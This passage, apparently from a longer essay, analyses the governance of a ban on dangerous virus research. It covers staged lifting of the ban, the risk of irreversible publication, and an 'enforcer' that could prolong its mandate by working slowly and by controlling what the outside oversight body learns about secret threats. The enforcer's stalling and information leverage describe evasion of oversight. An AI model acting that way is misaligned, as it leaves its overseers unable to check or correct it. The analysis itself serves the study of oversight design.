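Stagnation pressure could affect the target as well. The ban would end when the defenses are complete, and the enforcer would be building them, so it could prolong the ban by working slowly. The expiry date is meant to prevent this, but it could also end the ban with the defenses half finished. One remedy would be to let the outside body renew the ban while transferring the defensive work and its budget to someone else.

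Lifting a ban too early is harder to correct than lifting it too late. Keeping the ban for an unnecessary extra year delays research by a year, but nobody can take back a published list of dangerous viruses, even if the air filters later break down and nobody replaces them. The outside body could therefore lift the ban in stages, first allowing a few secure laboratories to do the experiments and deciding about publication later. However, each new laboratory would make a leak more likely.

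The outside body might also be unable to use its authority. It would depend on the enforcer for much of its information about secret threats, and the enforcer could always claim to have discovered a new one. Even if the body lifted the ban, the laboratories could reopen only if the enforcer let them.
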